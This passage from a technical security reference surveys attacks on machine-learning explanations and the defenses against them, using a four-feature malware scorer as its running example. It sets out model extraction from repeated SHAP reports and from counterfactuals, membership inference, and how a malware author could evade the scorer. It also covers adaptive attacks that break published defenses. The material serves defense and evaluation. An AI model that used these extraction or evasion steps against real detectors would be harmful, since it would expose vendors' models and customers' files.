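After 100 answers, an attacker who knows the features' averages can estimate all four weights to within about 0.1. An analyst who reads one report has only the information in the first row.

Averaging repeated explanations doesn't undo clipping and masking, because both alter the values in the same way each time. For the hardened explanation above, the average settles at 1.0 for packing, 0.9 for the missing signature, 0 for the autorun key and 1.0 for version information. From these the attacker would calculate weights of 1.43 for packing (the true weight is 2.0), 1.5 for the missing signature (1.5) and −1.67 for version information (−1.8), and nothing for the autorun key (1.0). Repeated queries therefore don't weaken this protection, but the analyst's report stays distorted too.

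A vendor could limit how often a customer submits the same file, but a malware author can add an unused string to each copy, which changes the file without changing the four features. Oksuz and colleagues also warn that attackers can spread their requests over many accounts and combine repeated noisy explanations. If the product draws new noise for each request, any noise small enough to leave one explanation useful is vulnerable to combining.

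### Noise that stays the same

The vendor can instead calculate the noise from the file and a secret key, so the same file always gets the same explanation. Submitting it 100 times then reveals no more than submitting it once. This also protects a customer if an outsider steals two reports on the same file. The key must stay secret, because an attacker who can reproduce the noise can subtract it.

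The protection depends on what the vendor treats as the same file. If the noise depends on the file's exact bytes, changing one byte produces a new draw, and averaging works as before. If it depends only on the features, the attacker has to submit files that differ in their features. The four-feature scorer has 16 possible files, half of them packed. The average SHAP value for packing over the eight packed files, minus the average over the other eight, gives the weight of 2.0 with an error of

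0.5 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.25.

A linear detector with more features offers many more combinations, and 100 packed and 100 unpacked files would reduce the error to 0.07. Averaging over files works here because packing has the same weight in every file in a linear model. In a neural network, its effect varies from file to file, so averaging is less accurate, although it may still work well enough if the files are very similar.

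Fixed noise also makes mistakes permanent. If the noise drawn for the flagged file ranks version information above packing, every analyst who opens the alert sees the wrong order.

*XRand* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2022) tested permanent changes of this kind on malware classifiers to defend against the SHAP-guided backdoor attack by Severi and colleagues. That attack adds up SHAP values over many files and builds its trigger from the features that most strongly suggest a harmless program.

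In this defense, the vendor first ranks the features by their total SHAP values over its own training files. Each of the top k features then either keeps its place or swaps with one of the next 50, and swaps that do less harm to fidelity are more likely. The vendor does this only once. For each submitted file, the product then changes the SHAP values as little as it can while respecting the swaps.

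The chance that a top feature keeps its place is

e^β / (e^β + 49),

where β depends on the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. If the vendor divides a budget of 1.0 equally among ten features, the paper's limit on β makes this chance at most about 2%. Almost all of the ten therefore move.

With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack's success against a boosted-tree classifier fell from 77.8% to 10.2% at this budget. Against a neural network, it fell to 5.3% at a budget of 10. Nguyen and colleagues found that the explanations remained about as faithful as ordinary SHAP. However, their test deletes the top 20% of features, about 470 of the 2,351, and the swaps affect only the first 60 places in the overall ranking, so the swaps would hardly change its result.

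XRand hides which features the classifier most associates with harmless files. The main experiments reran the original attack on the altered explanations but included no attack designed around the defense. Averaging repeated explanations would fail because the swaps are permanent. But an attacker who knew the settings would expect the true top ten features to be in places 11 to 60, and picking ten features from those places at random would find about two of them. The attacker might do better by training a surrogate on the classifier's predictions, which XRand doesn't change, and computing SHAP values for the surrogate.

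### Hiding the model from people who want to copy it

Attacks that copy a model can tolerate a lot of noise because they learn from many answers at once. In *Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained copies of image classifiers without real images, guided partly by explanations from Grad-CAM or LIME. According to Oksuz and colleagues, they also tested explanations altered by the fast gradient sign method, which shifts each value by a small fixed amount in a direction set by a gradient. This changed the attack's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points, on CIFAR-10, and by 0.49 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, so the attacker did not need to adapt. Even a visibly altered explanation can keep enough structure for a copy to learn from.

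Defenses for counterfactuals have fared better. *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) builds differential privacy into the network that generates the counterfactuals. The attacker trains a copy on the target's predictions and counterfactuals, and the experiments measure how often the copy agrees with the target. Oksuz and colleagues report that the private counterfactuals lowered this agreement toward the level of an attack without counterfactuals, while keeping some of their value as advice. The counterfactuals would then add almost no leakage, though the attacker can still copy the model from its predictions.

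This test was stricter than the one in *DeepLeak* in one respect, because the copy learned from the private counterfactuals themselves, but the attack method stayed the same. If the noise is added while the generator is being trained, repeated requests for the same counterfactual would not average it away. The formal guarantee covers the generator's training data, while the protection of the model is only an observed side effect. A later paper, *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (2025), compares differential privacy in the model, in the generator and in both, which is sensible because the two placements protect different things.

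Moving counterfactuals away from the decision boundary gives limited protection against model extraction. A robust counterfactual lies some distance beyond the boundary so that small changes don't reverse its classification. In work reviewed by Oksuz and colleagues, Otto and colleagues studied exact and robust counterfactuals for linear classifiers and recovered the classifier exactly from a few targeted queries. The result assumes that the service always returns the precise counterfactual its rule prescribes.

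Suppose a detector uses two measurements, a and b, and flags a file when 3a + 4b exceeds 10. The service starts at the file's point, goes straight to the boundary and 0.5 beyond it, and returns the point it reaches. The attacker doesn't know the 0.5 distance.

- The attacker submits (4, 2), which the detector flags, and the service returns (2.5, 0). The changes of −1.5 and −2 reveal that the weights are in the ratio 3 to 4.
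- The attacker submits (2.5, 0), which passes, and the service returns (3.1, 0.8) on the flagged side.

Both points lie 0.5 from the boundary, so their midpoint, (2.8, 0.4), is on it. The attacker knows the whole boundary after two queries. The margin makes each counterfactual more stable, but it doesn't hide the boundary because it is the same on both sides. An unpredictable margin would interfere with this calculation, but a persistent attacker could try to average out the variation.

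The Faithful Defense hides the decision boundary without adding noise. Oksuz and colleagues say it returns logical explanations that stay faithful but reveal less about where the decision changes. An example is a rule with an unnecessary condition, like the one that narrowed the malware scorer's explanation to a single combination of features. They present the method as a design against model extraction and report no result against an adaptive attacker. Such an attacker could collect many rules and combine them, as with the malware scorer. The defense doesn't protect training records or the file being explained.

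### Protecting one output and leaving another open

A vendor who protects only a model's predictions can still leak membership information through its explanations. *MemGuard* (2019) hides which records were in the training data by adding noise to the model's confidence scores. It designs the noise to fool an attacker's membership classifier, much as an evasion attack fools a malware detector. To limit distortion of the scores, it adds the noise only with a certain probability, and it never changes the predicted class.

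*Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) reports that stronger attacks succeeded against MemGuard significantly more often than its original evaluation had suggested. According to the paper, that evaluation "lacks consideration of strategic adversaries". MemGuard's noise doesn't change the predicted class, so an attacker who guesses "member" whenever the model's prediction is correct gets the same result with or without the noise.

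Liu and colleagues found the other weakness when they ran their explanation-assisted attack against a model protected by MemGuard. Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack reached areas under the curve of 0.872 to 0.885 with LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. This measure is the chance that the attack rates a random member above a random non-member, so guessing would score 0.5. In an undefended CIFAR-100 setting, the attack reached about 0.915 to 0.931 across seven explanation methods. MemGuard may therefore have weakened the attack somewhat, but the settings may differ.

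The attack did not have to defeat MemGuard's noise, because the explanations carried none. Protecting only the explanations leaves the predictions exposed. The fraud-detection defense, for example, releases the same predictions as before, and Gul and Homayounvala did not test what an attacker could learn from predictions and noisy explanations together.

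## Proven guarantees and what they leave uncovered

A certified guarantee holds against every attack within its stated limits, including attacks by people who know the defense, whereas an experiment shows only that the attacks someone tried have failed. But a guarantee may apply to a smoothed model that the vendor doesn't deploy, cover only smaller changes than real attackers make, or protect training records but not the file being explained.

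### Constant gradients inside a linear region

The on/off states of a ReLU network's units divide the input space into flat-sided regions. The gradient is constant within each region, a property Milli and colleagues used to copy such networks, and jumps where two regions meet. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces distortion attacks on ReLU networks to these jumps, since an attacker who crosses from one region into the next changes the gradient but barely changes the score.

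Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, turned this geometry into a guarantee. They compute how far the input lies from the nearest side of its region:

radius = smallest value of |z| / ‖∇z‖ over all units.

Here z is a unit's value before the ReLU step, and ∇z is its gradient with respect to the input. Every input closer than the radius has exactly the same gradient.

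Suppose a small network has the score max(3a + 4b − 5, 0) − 2 × max(a − 0.9, 0), and a and b are both 1. The first unit has a value of 2 and a gradient of size 5, so it switches off at a distance of 0.4. The second has a value of 0.1 and a gradient of size 1, so it switches off at a distance of 0.1. The certified radius is the smaller distance, 0.1. Inside it the gradient is (1, 4). Just beyond it, where a falls below 0.9, the gradient becomes (3, 4) and a looks three times as important.

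Lee and colleagues also trained networks to have larger regions. The table shows their results for a four-layer network on MNIST.

| Training | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Regions occupied by 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 10,000 |
| For larger regions | 98% | 0.0092 | 9,986 |
| For larger regions, more strongly | 97% | 0.0297 | 8,523 |

The middle row shows a fifteenfold gain with no visible loss of accuracy. In the last row, some regions contained both 1s and 7s, so the gradient gave the same explanation for two different digits.

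These radii are small for security purposes. Switching one yes/no feature moves a file by a distance of 1, more than 30 times the best median radius in the table. Even the best-protected image had a radius of 0.43. Lee and colleagues tested images and speech recordings, so their results don't give the radius of a malware network, but *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) also found the regions of normally trained networks too small for meaningful guarantees. Radii are also harder to compute for larger networks. For a ResNet on color photographs, Lee and colleagues searched for large gradient changes near each image instead of certifying a radius, and training for larger regions reduced the median change they found by about 6%.

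The guarantee does have two strengths. It describes the deployed network itself, and it covers fidelity as well as stability, because inside the radius

score of the altered input = old score + gradient · change

holds exactly. An attacker who receives the gradient, the score and the radius can use the same equation, and so has a perfect copy of the model within that radius. Widening the regions makes the explanation more stable and the copy larger.

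### Certifying a ranking with random noise

Randomized smoothing makes no demands on the network's design. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, used it to certify how many of an explanation's top K pixels will stay in the top K after an attack. Their method has three steps:

1. Add random noise to the image many times and compute a gradient map for each noisy copy.
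2. In each map, set a fixed share of the largest entries to 1 and the rest to 0.
3. Average the maps. Each pixel's result, p, is the share of noisy copies in which it made the cut.

The proof rests on how slowly such an average can change. Let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker moves the image by at most ρ, then Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most ρ/σ. Pixel i therefore stays ahead of pixel j whenever

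Φ⁻¹(p_i) − Φ⁻¹(p_j) ≥ 2ρ/σ,

because the attack can push one down and the other up by ρ/σ each.

Suppose σ is 0.2, ρ is 0.03 and K is 10. A pixel that passed the cutoff in 90% of the copies provably stays ahead of every pixel below about 83.7%. If the eighth-ranked pixel has 90% and the twelfth has 80%, at least eight of the top ten stay in the top ten. If only seven did, three lower-ranked pixels would have entered, and at least one of them must have ranked thirteenth or lower. But the original top eight all still rank above that pixel, so they would all be in the top ten too, which contradicts the assumption that only seven stayed.

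The vendor must also allow for sampling error, because it draws only a finite number of noisy copies. With 50 copies of a standard ImageNet photograph, this error raises the required gap between two pixels to at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the guarantee useless. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which cut the error in each average to 0.031. They also tried a scaled variant of SmoothGrad that averages the sizes of the gradient's entries without the 0/1 step, but its guarantees were still too weak to be useful.

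In their main ImageNet test, Levine and colleagues gave the attacker a budget of ρ = 0.03 for the whole photograph. That is enough to change one color value of one pixel by 7 steps out of 255, or 58 color values by one step each. Real attacks can make far larger changes without anyone noticing. Under larger attacks on CIFAR-10, their method held up much better than SmoothGrad, but the certificate was loose at those sizes, so most of that resistance was measured rather than proven.

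Ordinary adversarial training, which stabilizes predictions, hardly stabilized explanations on MNIST. Under attack, explanations kept 58.5% of their top pixels, compared with 57.3% for a normally trained network. Adversarial training aimed at the explanations kept more than 80%, but without a proven guarantee.

A certificate for the overlap doesn't identify the pixels that an analyst can rely on. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. They mark a pixel as important if it makes the cut in more than a share τ of the noisy copies, as unimportant if it misses the cut in more than τ of them, and otherwise abstain. Each mark holds within a distance of

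R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ).

With σ = 0.2, a 75% threshold certifies a distance of 0.13 and a 90% threshold certifies 0.26, but the stricter threshold leaves more pixels unmarked. More noise also increases the certified distance, though the classifier handles the noisier images less well.

Anani and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers. LRP and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and measures how the classifier's score changes, gave the best balance of certified pixels, correct location and fidelity. The researchers measured fidelity with a deletion test, so the proof covers only the stability of the pixel attributions.

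In both methods, the vendor keeps its classifier and smooths only the explanation. The certified ranking is therefore an average over noisy inputs and may differ from the explanation of the actual file.

This type of noise works poorly on malware features. Certifying against a change to a single yes/no feature at a 90% threshold requires σ of about 0.78. That much noise pushes roughly a quarter of the zeros above 0.5, so each noisy copy describes a file with many features it doesn't have. A malware author who adds 400 unused strings moves the file a distance of 20, and certifying against that would require σ of about 15.6, which is enough noise to wipe out the original file's features.

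### Features that are enough for the verdict

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) uses "stability" in another sense. Its explanations are sets of selected features, and an explanation is stable if the model's prediction from those features alone stays the same when any of the others are added.

They obtain this from random masking. The smoothed model keeps each feature with probability λ, sets the rest to zero, and averages the original model's class probabilities over many such masks. Revealing one extra feature changes only the masks that keep it, which are a share λ of the total, so no averaged probability moves by more than λ. If the leading class is ahead by a gap, the verdict therefore survives the addition of any

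r = gap / (2λ)

features. With λ = 1/8 and a gap of 0.8, r is 3.2, so the guarantee covers three added features.

Since the gap can't exceed 1, λ must be 1/2 or less to cover even one feature. At λ = 1/8 the limit is four features, or 6% of the 64 patches into which Xue and colleagues divided each photograph. Their attacks suggested that the explanations often tolerated additions of up to half the image, so the proven limit is conservative. Accuracy fell as the masks hid more, especially for ResNet-50 and less so for two transformer models. The vendor would have to deploy the masked model and accept its lower accuracy, or explain one model and use another.

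The four-feature malware scorer shows what this notion leaves out. The flagged file's "packed" and "unsigned" features alone score 1.5, and the scorer still flags the file whichever of its other features are revealed. An explanation that selects these two features is therefore fully stable in Xue and colleagues' sense, even without smoothing. But the malware's author can get the file past the scorer by adding version information and dropping the autorun key, because the guarantee covers only revealing features the file already has, not changing them.

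In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) test the original model directly instead of a smoothed version. They add random sets of features to the explanation and count how often the prediction stays the same. About 740 samples are enough to estimate this rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, whatever the size of the model. In one of their examples, a network classified an image as a sea turtle from the patches LIME selected, but adding three more patches changed the prediction to coral reef.

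This avoids the mismatch between models, but it replaces the worst case with an average. If 299 random additions all leave the verdict unchanged, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of additions would flip it. With 16 of 64 patches selected, there are 18,473 ways to add at most three more, so about 185 of them might still flip the verdict, and an attacker needs only one.

*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) is one of two 2026 methods that set limits closer to what a malware author does. It assumes the attacker can change only a limited number of features, but can change each by any amount. It works with a classifier that makes a prediction from each of many random groups of features and takes the majority vote. Suppose 100 groups vote 70 to 30 for "malicious". To get a majority for "harmless", the attacker must switch at least 21 votes, and only groups that contain a changed feature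 can switch. If the attacker changed three features, at least one of them is in seven or more of the switched groups, so it must matter to the new verdict. The proof gives a minimum number of changed features that will appear among the top-ranked ones, which exposes an attacker who tries to flip the verdict while keeping the explanation the same.

The guarantee holds for the voting classifier, so a vendor has to deploy that classifier to benefit from it. It also requires a cap on the number of changed features, but a program's author can add strings with almost no effort.

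*FAME* (2026) searches for a small set of features that provably fixes a neural network's verdict while all the others vary within a stated range. The malware scorer's rule "packed, unsigned and without version information" is such a set, and dropping any of its conditions would break the proof. The guarantee holds for the deployed model, and the range can include any functional edit to the remaining features. It certifies fidelity but not stability, because four different sets of three conditions pass the test for the flagged file, and a tool may return any of them.

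### What differential privacy promises

Proofs about leakage mostly rely on differential privacy. Training is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record,

Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ.

A small ε means that one record can hardly affect the outcome, and δ allows for a tiny chance of failure.

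Explanations inherit this protection if they depend only on the trained model and the submitted file. For any set E of explanations, let S be the set of models that would produce an explanation in E for that file. The explanation falls in E exactly when training produced a model in S, so the inequality carries over with the same ε and δ. It also holds for any number of explanations, since they all come from the same model.

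Explanations no longer inherit the model's privacy guarantee when the explainer uses private data of its own, as SHAP does when it averages over customers' records. The algorithms in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) limit what explanations reveal about this data, and rely on private training or private predictions to protect the training data. The basic algorithm uses some of the privacy budget on every request. An adaptive version uses much less by reusing explanations it has already released, and a third produces explanations without using any more. Private training makes the explanation data harder to protect, because the irregular decision boundaries of privately trained models slow the algorithms down, which uses up more of the budget.

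The malware scorer allows a simple version of this. If each report used fresh noise and a budget of 0.1, 100 reports would use up to 10. If the vendor instead adds noise to the four averages once and computes every report from the noisy averages, later reports use no additional budget.

The size of ε determines whether the promise has any force. Let S contain every outcome that makes the attacker say "this record was in the training data". The inequality then becomes

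true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

The table applies it at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, leaving out δ, which is normally far smaller.

| ε | e^ε | Largest share of members an attacker can identify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2.3 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 403 | 40% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No limit (the formula gives 298%) |

At ε = 8 the bound on the attack's success rate exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Applying the inequality to the opposite answer, "not in the training data", lowers the cap only to 99.97%. A vendor that wants to guarantee a rate near 1% needs an ε of about 2.3. Attacks may succeed far less often than the bound allows, but a vendor that counts on this is relying on experiments rather than proof. The 62% that *DeepLeak* measured for a privately trained model is possible only if ε was at least 6.4 or if the score captured something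 besides membership.

The guarantee also applies to one record at a time. For a customer who uploaded ten related documents, the limit for the group is ten times ε, so an ε of 2.3 per document becomes 23 for all ten.

### What private training leaves open

Private training doesn't protect the explained file, which isn't part of the training data. Even if the vendor trained the malware scorer privately, a stranger with a stolen SHAP report could work out all four features of the customer's file. Gradients can also identify an input. In Lee and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network, each of the 10,000 test images had a unique set of gradients, so anyone with the network and a list of candidate images could tell which image a gradient report described.

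A vendor could extend the idea to the file itself. Nguyen and colleagues apply local differential privacy, which compares two inputs instead of two datasets, to a ranking of features. Applied to whole files, it would require any two files to produce similar explanations. Suppose the product reports each of the four features correctly with some probability and otherwise reports the opposite. With a total ε of 1, it could report each feature correctly only 56% of the time. With ε = 8, this would rise to 88%, but the stranger would learn nearly as much as the analyst.

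Private training doesn't stop copying either. The privacy guarantee limits the influence of a single record, while an extraction attack learns the model's overall behavior. Oksuz and colleagues point out that one gradient reveals all the weights of a linear model, however the vendor trained it. The stolen copy inherits the protection of the training records, which may reassure customers but doesn't help the vendor.

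### Which properties a proof covers together

| Guarantee | Fidelity | Stability | Leakage | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regions (Lee and colleagues) | Exact within the radius | Same gradient within the radius | Gives away a local copy | Small distance |
| Smoothed rankings (Levine and colleagues; Anani and colleagues) | Only measured | Top pixels keep their place | Not covered | Small distance |
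| Random masking (Xue and colleagues) | Selected features are enough, for the masked model | Verdict survives added features | Not covered | A few features |
| Voting groups (*EnsembleSHAP*) | Changed features show up when the verdict flips | Doesn't keep the explanation fixed | Not covered | Number of changed features |
| Sufficient features (*FAME*) | Selected features fix the verdict | Not covered | Not covered | Stated range |
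| Private training | Not covered | Not covered for altered inputs | Training records only | One record, given ε |

No proof in the table covers all three properties. Linear regions cover two, fidelity and stability, for the model the vendor actually uses.

A vendor can add partial protection against leakage by combining two proofs. Suppose it trains a ReLU network with differential privacy and releases each file's gradient with its certified radius. Both depend only on the network and the file, so they keep the differential privacy guarantee for the training records. The explanation is then provably faithful, stable within the radius, and private in that one sense. But it still gives the attacker an exact local copy of the detector and may identify the explained file, and private training may reduce accuracy. Evidence from MNIST suggests the radius would also be too small to cover switching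 a single feature.

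## When an explanation defense should count as holding

Existing proofs cover small changes or one kind of secret, so vendors have to judge most explanation defenses by experiment. The strength of that evidence depends on who chose the attacks and what they knew about the defense.

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a writer on military ciphers, addressed the same question in 1883 when he argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Users can replace a stolen key quickly, but replacing the design takes far longer, and enemies can learn it from captured equipment or former employees. In an explanation defense, the design includes the type of noise, the clipping limits and the rule for choosing which features to show. The key might be the secret number the product uses to generate its noise.

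### How defenses fared when attackers adapted

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, applied this thinking to ten published methods for protecting image classifiers by detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier. They considered three attackers: one who didn't know there was a detector, one who knew the type of detector and how its designers had trained it, and one who knew everything about it, including its parameters. Six of the ten methods did much worse than their designers had believed even against the first attacker, who simply used a stronger attack. The third attacker evaded all ten.

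One detector runs an image through the network many times, switching off random units each time, and flags the image if the outputs vary. It still caught 60% of the altered images in the first attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for it, and a designer who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that it resisted informed attackers. They found that the attack's objective was hard to optimize and replaced it with one that required the image to fool many random versions of the network at once, which succeeded 98% of the time. The new attack had to alter CIFAR-10 photographs about five times as much as an attack on an undefended network, but people still couldn't see the difference.

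Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference whose designers claimed, without a formal proof, that they resisted attackers with full access to the network. Seven of the nine worked by depriving the attacker of a useful gradient, for example by adding a step that has no gradient or by changing the input at random. Athalye and colleagues approximated the missing gradients and averaged over the random changes, which defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

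The designers of one randomized defense dismissed averaging over many random choices as computationally impossible. The classifier kept 32.8% accuracy in their own strongest test but fell to 0% against an attack that used such averaging. Averaging removes noise that is drawn anew for each explanation in much the same way.

A weak attack can also damage the defense itself if the defense trains on it. Another of the nine combined a new way of encoding pixels with adversarial training, and its designers reported 80% accuracy under attack. A better attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone. The combined network had trained on images altered by a weak attack, which left it vulnerable to a strong one. The same could happen to a network that trains on distorted explanations, as Noppel proposes, if the attack that produces the distortions is weak.

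Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack has failed for technical reasons, in which case its failure is not evidence that the defense works. Two of these signs are that random guessing succeeds where the attack doesn't, and that the attack fails even when it may alter the input without limit. The second check carries over easily to attacks that distort explanations. An attacker with no limit can turn a file into any other file with the same verdict, and so produce that file's explanation. An attack that can't do this even without a limit is faulty.

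Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that designers tested almost no new defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. The researchers selected thirteen recent defenses, most of which had passed such a test, and got around them all. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without working out how to adapt it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than the designers' own and needed only well-known tools, but no single strategy would have worked against every defense. The researchers conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, and they add that breaking a defense doesn't show that the idea behind it is worthless.

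A designer's own adaptive test is therefore weak evidence, though much better than no test. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study from late 2025, reached a similar conclusion about defenses for language models.

### The most exposed record

Tests of privacy defenses can also mislead because a figure for the whole dataset can hide the people who lose the most privacy. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) illustrate this with a "defense" that reveals whether one particular person is in the training data and nothing about anyone else. In a training set of 25,000 records, an attacker who identifies that person has found 0.004% of the members. The defense therefore passes the usual tests, even those that report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, and it looks even safer as the dataset grows.

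Real models show the same pattern. Aerni and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with LiRA, which, like the stronger attack by Li and colleagues, compares models trained with and without a record. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified about 4% of all members, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed image. The most exposed images were mislabeled, ambiguous (such as a bird on a car) or unusual (such as a boat on land).

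Measuring each image separately took 20,000 trained models, so Aerni and colleagues propose a test that needs fewer. It uses planted records, called canaries, that imitate the most exposed ones. They mislabeled 500 images to serve as canaries and trained 64 models, each with a random half of the canaries. This produces 16,000 guesses about members and 16,000 about non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows 16 false positives. The result closely matched that for the most exposed image. Testing the 500 most exposed natural images instead would have given only 63%, because exposure drops quickly after the first few.

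The researchers then retested five privacy defenses on CIFAR-10, adapting the attack and the canaries to each where necessary. None protected the most exposed records. The attack identified between twice and more than 50 times as many canaries as ordinary members, and the ranking of the defenses changed. One defense, which trains the final model on synthetic images instead of private ones, had looked like one of the most private, but the attack identified 72.2% of its canaries, the second-worst result.

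The defense SELENA trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains the final model on each record using only the answers of models that never saw that record. Its designers proved that those answers reveal nothing about a record if someone asks about that record alone. But a mislabeled image can also affect the models' answers about a near-duplicate, and those answers carry the wrong label into the final model. The attack identified 13.8% of mislabeled canaries, and 52.7% when each could have a duplicate in the training data.

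Aerni and colleagues also compared the five defenses with differentially private training that used so little noise that ε exceeded 100 million, which is too high to guarantee any privacy. Even so, every one of the five with similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much. The researchers found no earlier evaluation of the five that included a privately trained model with more than 80% accuracy. All these attacks used the model's predictions or internal outputs and one set of photographs, so the figures don't transfer to explanations. The same method can be used for explanations, with canaries that suit the explainer. For a malware detector, harmless programs labeled as malicious would be a good first choice.

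### What a study of leakage should report

Studies of explanation attacks leave out so much that readers often can't compare them. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend in their 2026 review that every study report the following:

- the protected asset and exactly what the attack produces;
- what the attacker knows about the model, separately from what the product returns;
- the explanation, and which of the five routes the attacker uses to get it;
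- whether the caller, the data subject and the adversary are the same person;
- the attacker's own data and how closely it resembles the vendor's;
- the number of requests and, where possible, the number of model evaluations behind them;
- the result of the same attack with predictions alone;
- suitable measures, such as the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate for membership inference and a curve of agreement against queries for model extraction;
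- how results vary across records, models and types of data;
- the defenses tested and the channels that remain open.

Queries are easy to miscount. A customer who asks the product for a LIME explanation makes one request, and the product may evaluate its model 500 times to answer it. A customer who computes the same explanation without the vendor's help has to send all 500 variations of the input. Two studies could therefore both report "one explanation" when the attacker sent one request in the first and 500 in the second.

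The checklist covers only leakage. Noppel and Wressnegger provide a counterpart for distorted explanations by stating the constraints each kind of attacker must meet. For example, an attacker who tampers with a model must keep either its accuracy or its mistakes close to the original's, because a customer's tests would otherwise expose the change.

### A standard with four grades

Neither scheme settles when to accept a defense. The standard below is this reference's own synthesis of the recommendations above:

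1. The claim names the asset, the attacker and the limits within which it should hold.
2. The testers measure fidelity, stability and leakage on the same model with the same settings.
3. They measure fidelity directly, without using stability, plausibility or the model's accuracy in its place.
4. They rebuild the attack for the defense. The attacker may combine many answers and may bypass the explainer.
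5. Outside parties can repeat the test.
6. The result is one of four grades.

No test can refute a claim such as "our explanations preserve privacy". A testable claim for the four-feature malware scorer would be that an attacker who knows the features' averages and how the product adds noise can't estimate any weight to within 0.3 by submitting 100 files. If the product adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each SHAP value, the attacker's typical error in estimating packing's weight falls to 0.29 after six submissions, so the claim is false.

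The scorer also shows why all three properties should be measured at the same settings. With noise of 0.05, a report puts packing and version information in the wrong order about three times in a million, but one reply reveals the weight for packing to within about 0.07. With noise of 0.5, the attacker's error is ten times as large, but a third of reports have the wrong order. A vendor could accurately report the ordering error at 0.05 and the attacker's error at 0.5, but no single product would achieve both.

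A direct fidelity test compares the explanation with the deployed model, and its report includes the baseline and the changes made to the features. If the vendor explains a smoothed copy of the model, the test still has to use the deployed one.

Rebuilding an attack on leakage involves at least three steps. The attacker trains on hardened explanations, combines repeated answers with each other and with the predictions, and tries to compute explanations from predictions or a surrogate instead of using the vendor's explainer. Oksuz and colleagues note that researchers often test altered explanations against a fixed attacker, who does none of this. Testers should also publish the attacks that failed, since a later attacker can learn from them, and compare the defense with a simple one, such as random noise that reduces fidelity by the same amount.

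Repeating a test requires the code and settings, and it helps to have the trained model. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested because the designers hadn't released code. A vendor that can't publish its detector could release a similar one trained on public files, or give independent testers access under contract.

| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Broken | An attack within the claim's limits did more than the claim allows |
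| Untested | Nobody has tried an attack rebuilt for the defense, however well it did against other attacks |
| Held against named attackers | Rebuilt attacks stayed within what the claim allows, and the grade lists them with their budgets and dates |
| Proven within limits | A proof about the deployed model covers every attack inside stated limits |

Each claim about a defense gets its own grade, so one defense can have several. The claim that the differentially private counterfactual generator protects its own training data is proven, if the privacy budget is small enough to give meaningful protection. The claim that it also stops attackers from copying the model is untested, because the experiments used an existing attack rather than one designed against this defense.

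A defense with a proof isn't always better than one that has withstood attacks. A proof may cover only tiny changes to a file, and SELENA's proof did not cover the case that mattered. Private training with a very large ε has a valid but meaningless guarantee, yet it did better in experiments than defenses designed without a formal guarantee.

### Two defenses under the standard

*DeepLeak* is the main published attempt to harden many kinds of explanation against membership inference. Rieger and Hansen proposed averaging several explanation methods to keep an explanation correct when someone alters the input.

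| Requirement | *DeepLeak* | Averaging several methods |
|---|---|---|
| Asset and attacker | Training images, against an attacker who sees only explanations | The explanation of an altered photograph, against an attacker who knows the network |
| Properties measured together | Leakage and stability | Stability |
| Direct fidelity test | No, sensitivity took its place | No, the supporting argument assumes one true explanation |
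| Attack rebuilt for the defense | Not reported | Yes, aimed at the average itself |
| Combined answers and bypass | Not tested | Attacker already has the network |
| Outside repetition | Code is public | Network and photographs are public |

The grade for *DeepLeak* is "untested" on the claim that hardened explanations hide training images from an attacker who knows the defense. Its attack uses neither the predicted label nor the confidence score, which *DeepLeak* presents as a strength because it shows how much explanations reveal on their own. But a real customer usually sees at least the prediction and could combine it with the explanation. The reported leakage is also a share of all members, so a few images may be far more exposed than the figures suggest.

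*DeepLeak* would already fall short of a stricter claim that no attacker can identify more than 1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, since its designers measured 20.02% for hardened anchors on CIFAR-100. To earn a better grade, it would need a test in which the attacker trains on hardened explanations, receives many answers per image along with the predictions, and looks for planted records. Outsiders could run this test using the public code.

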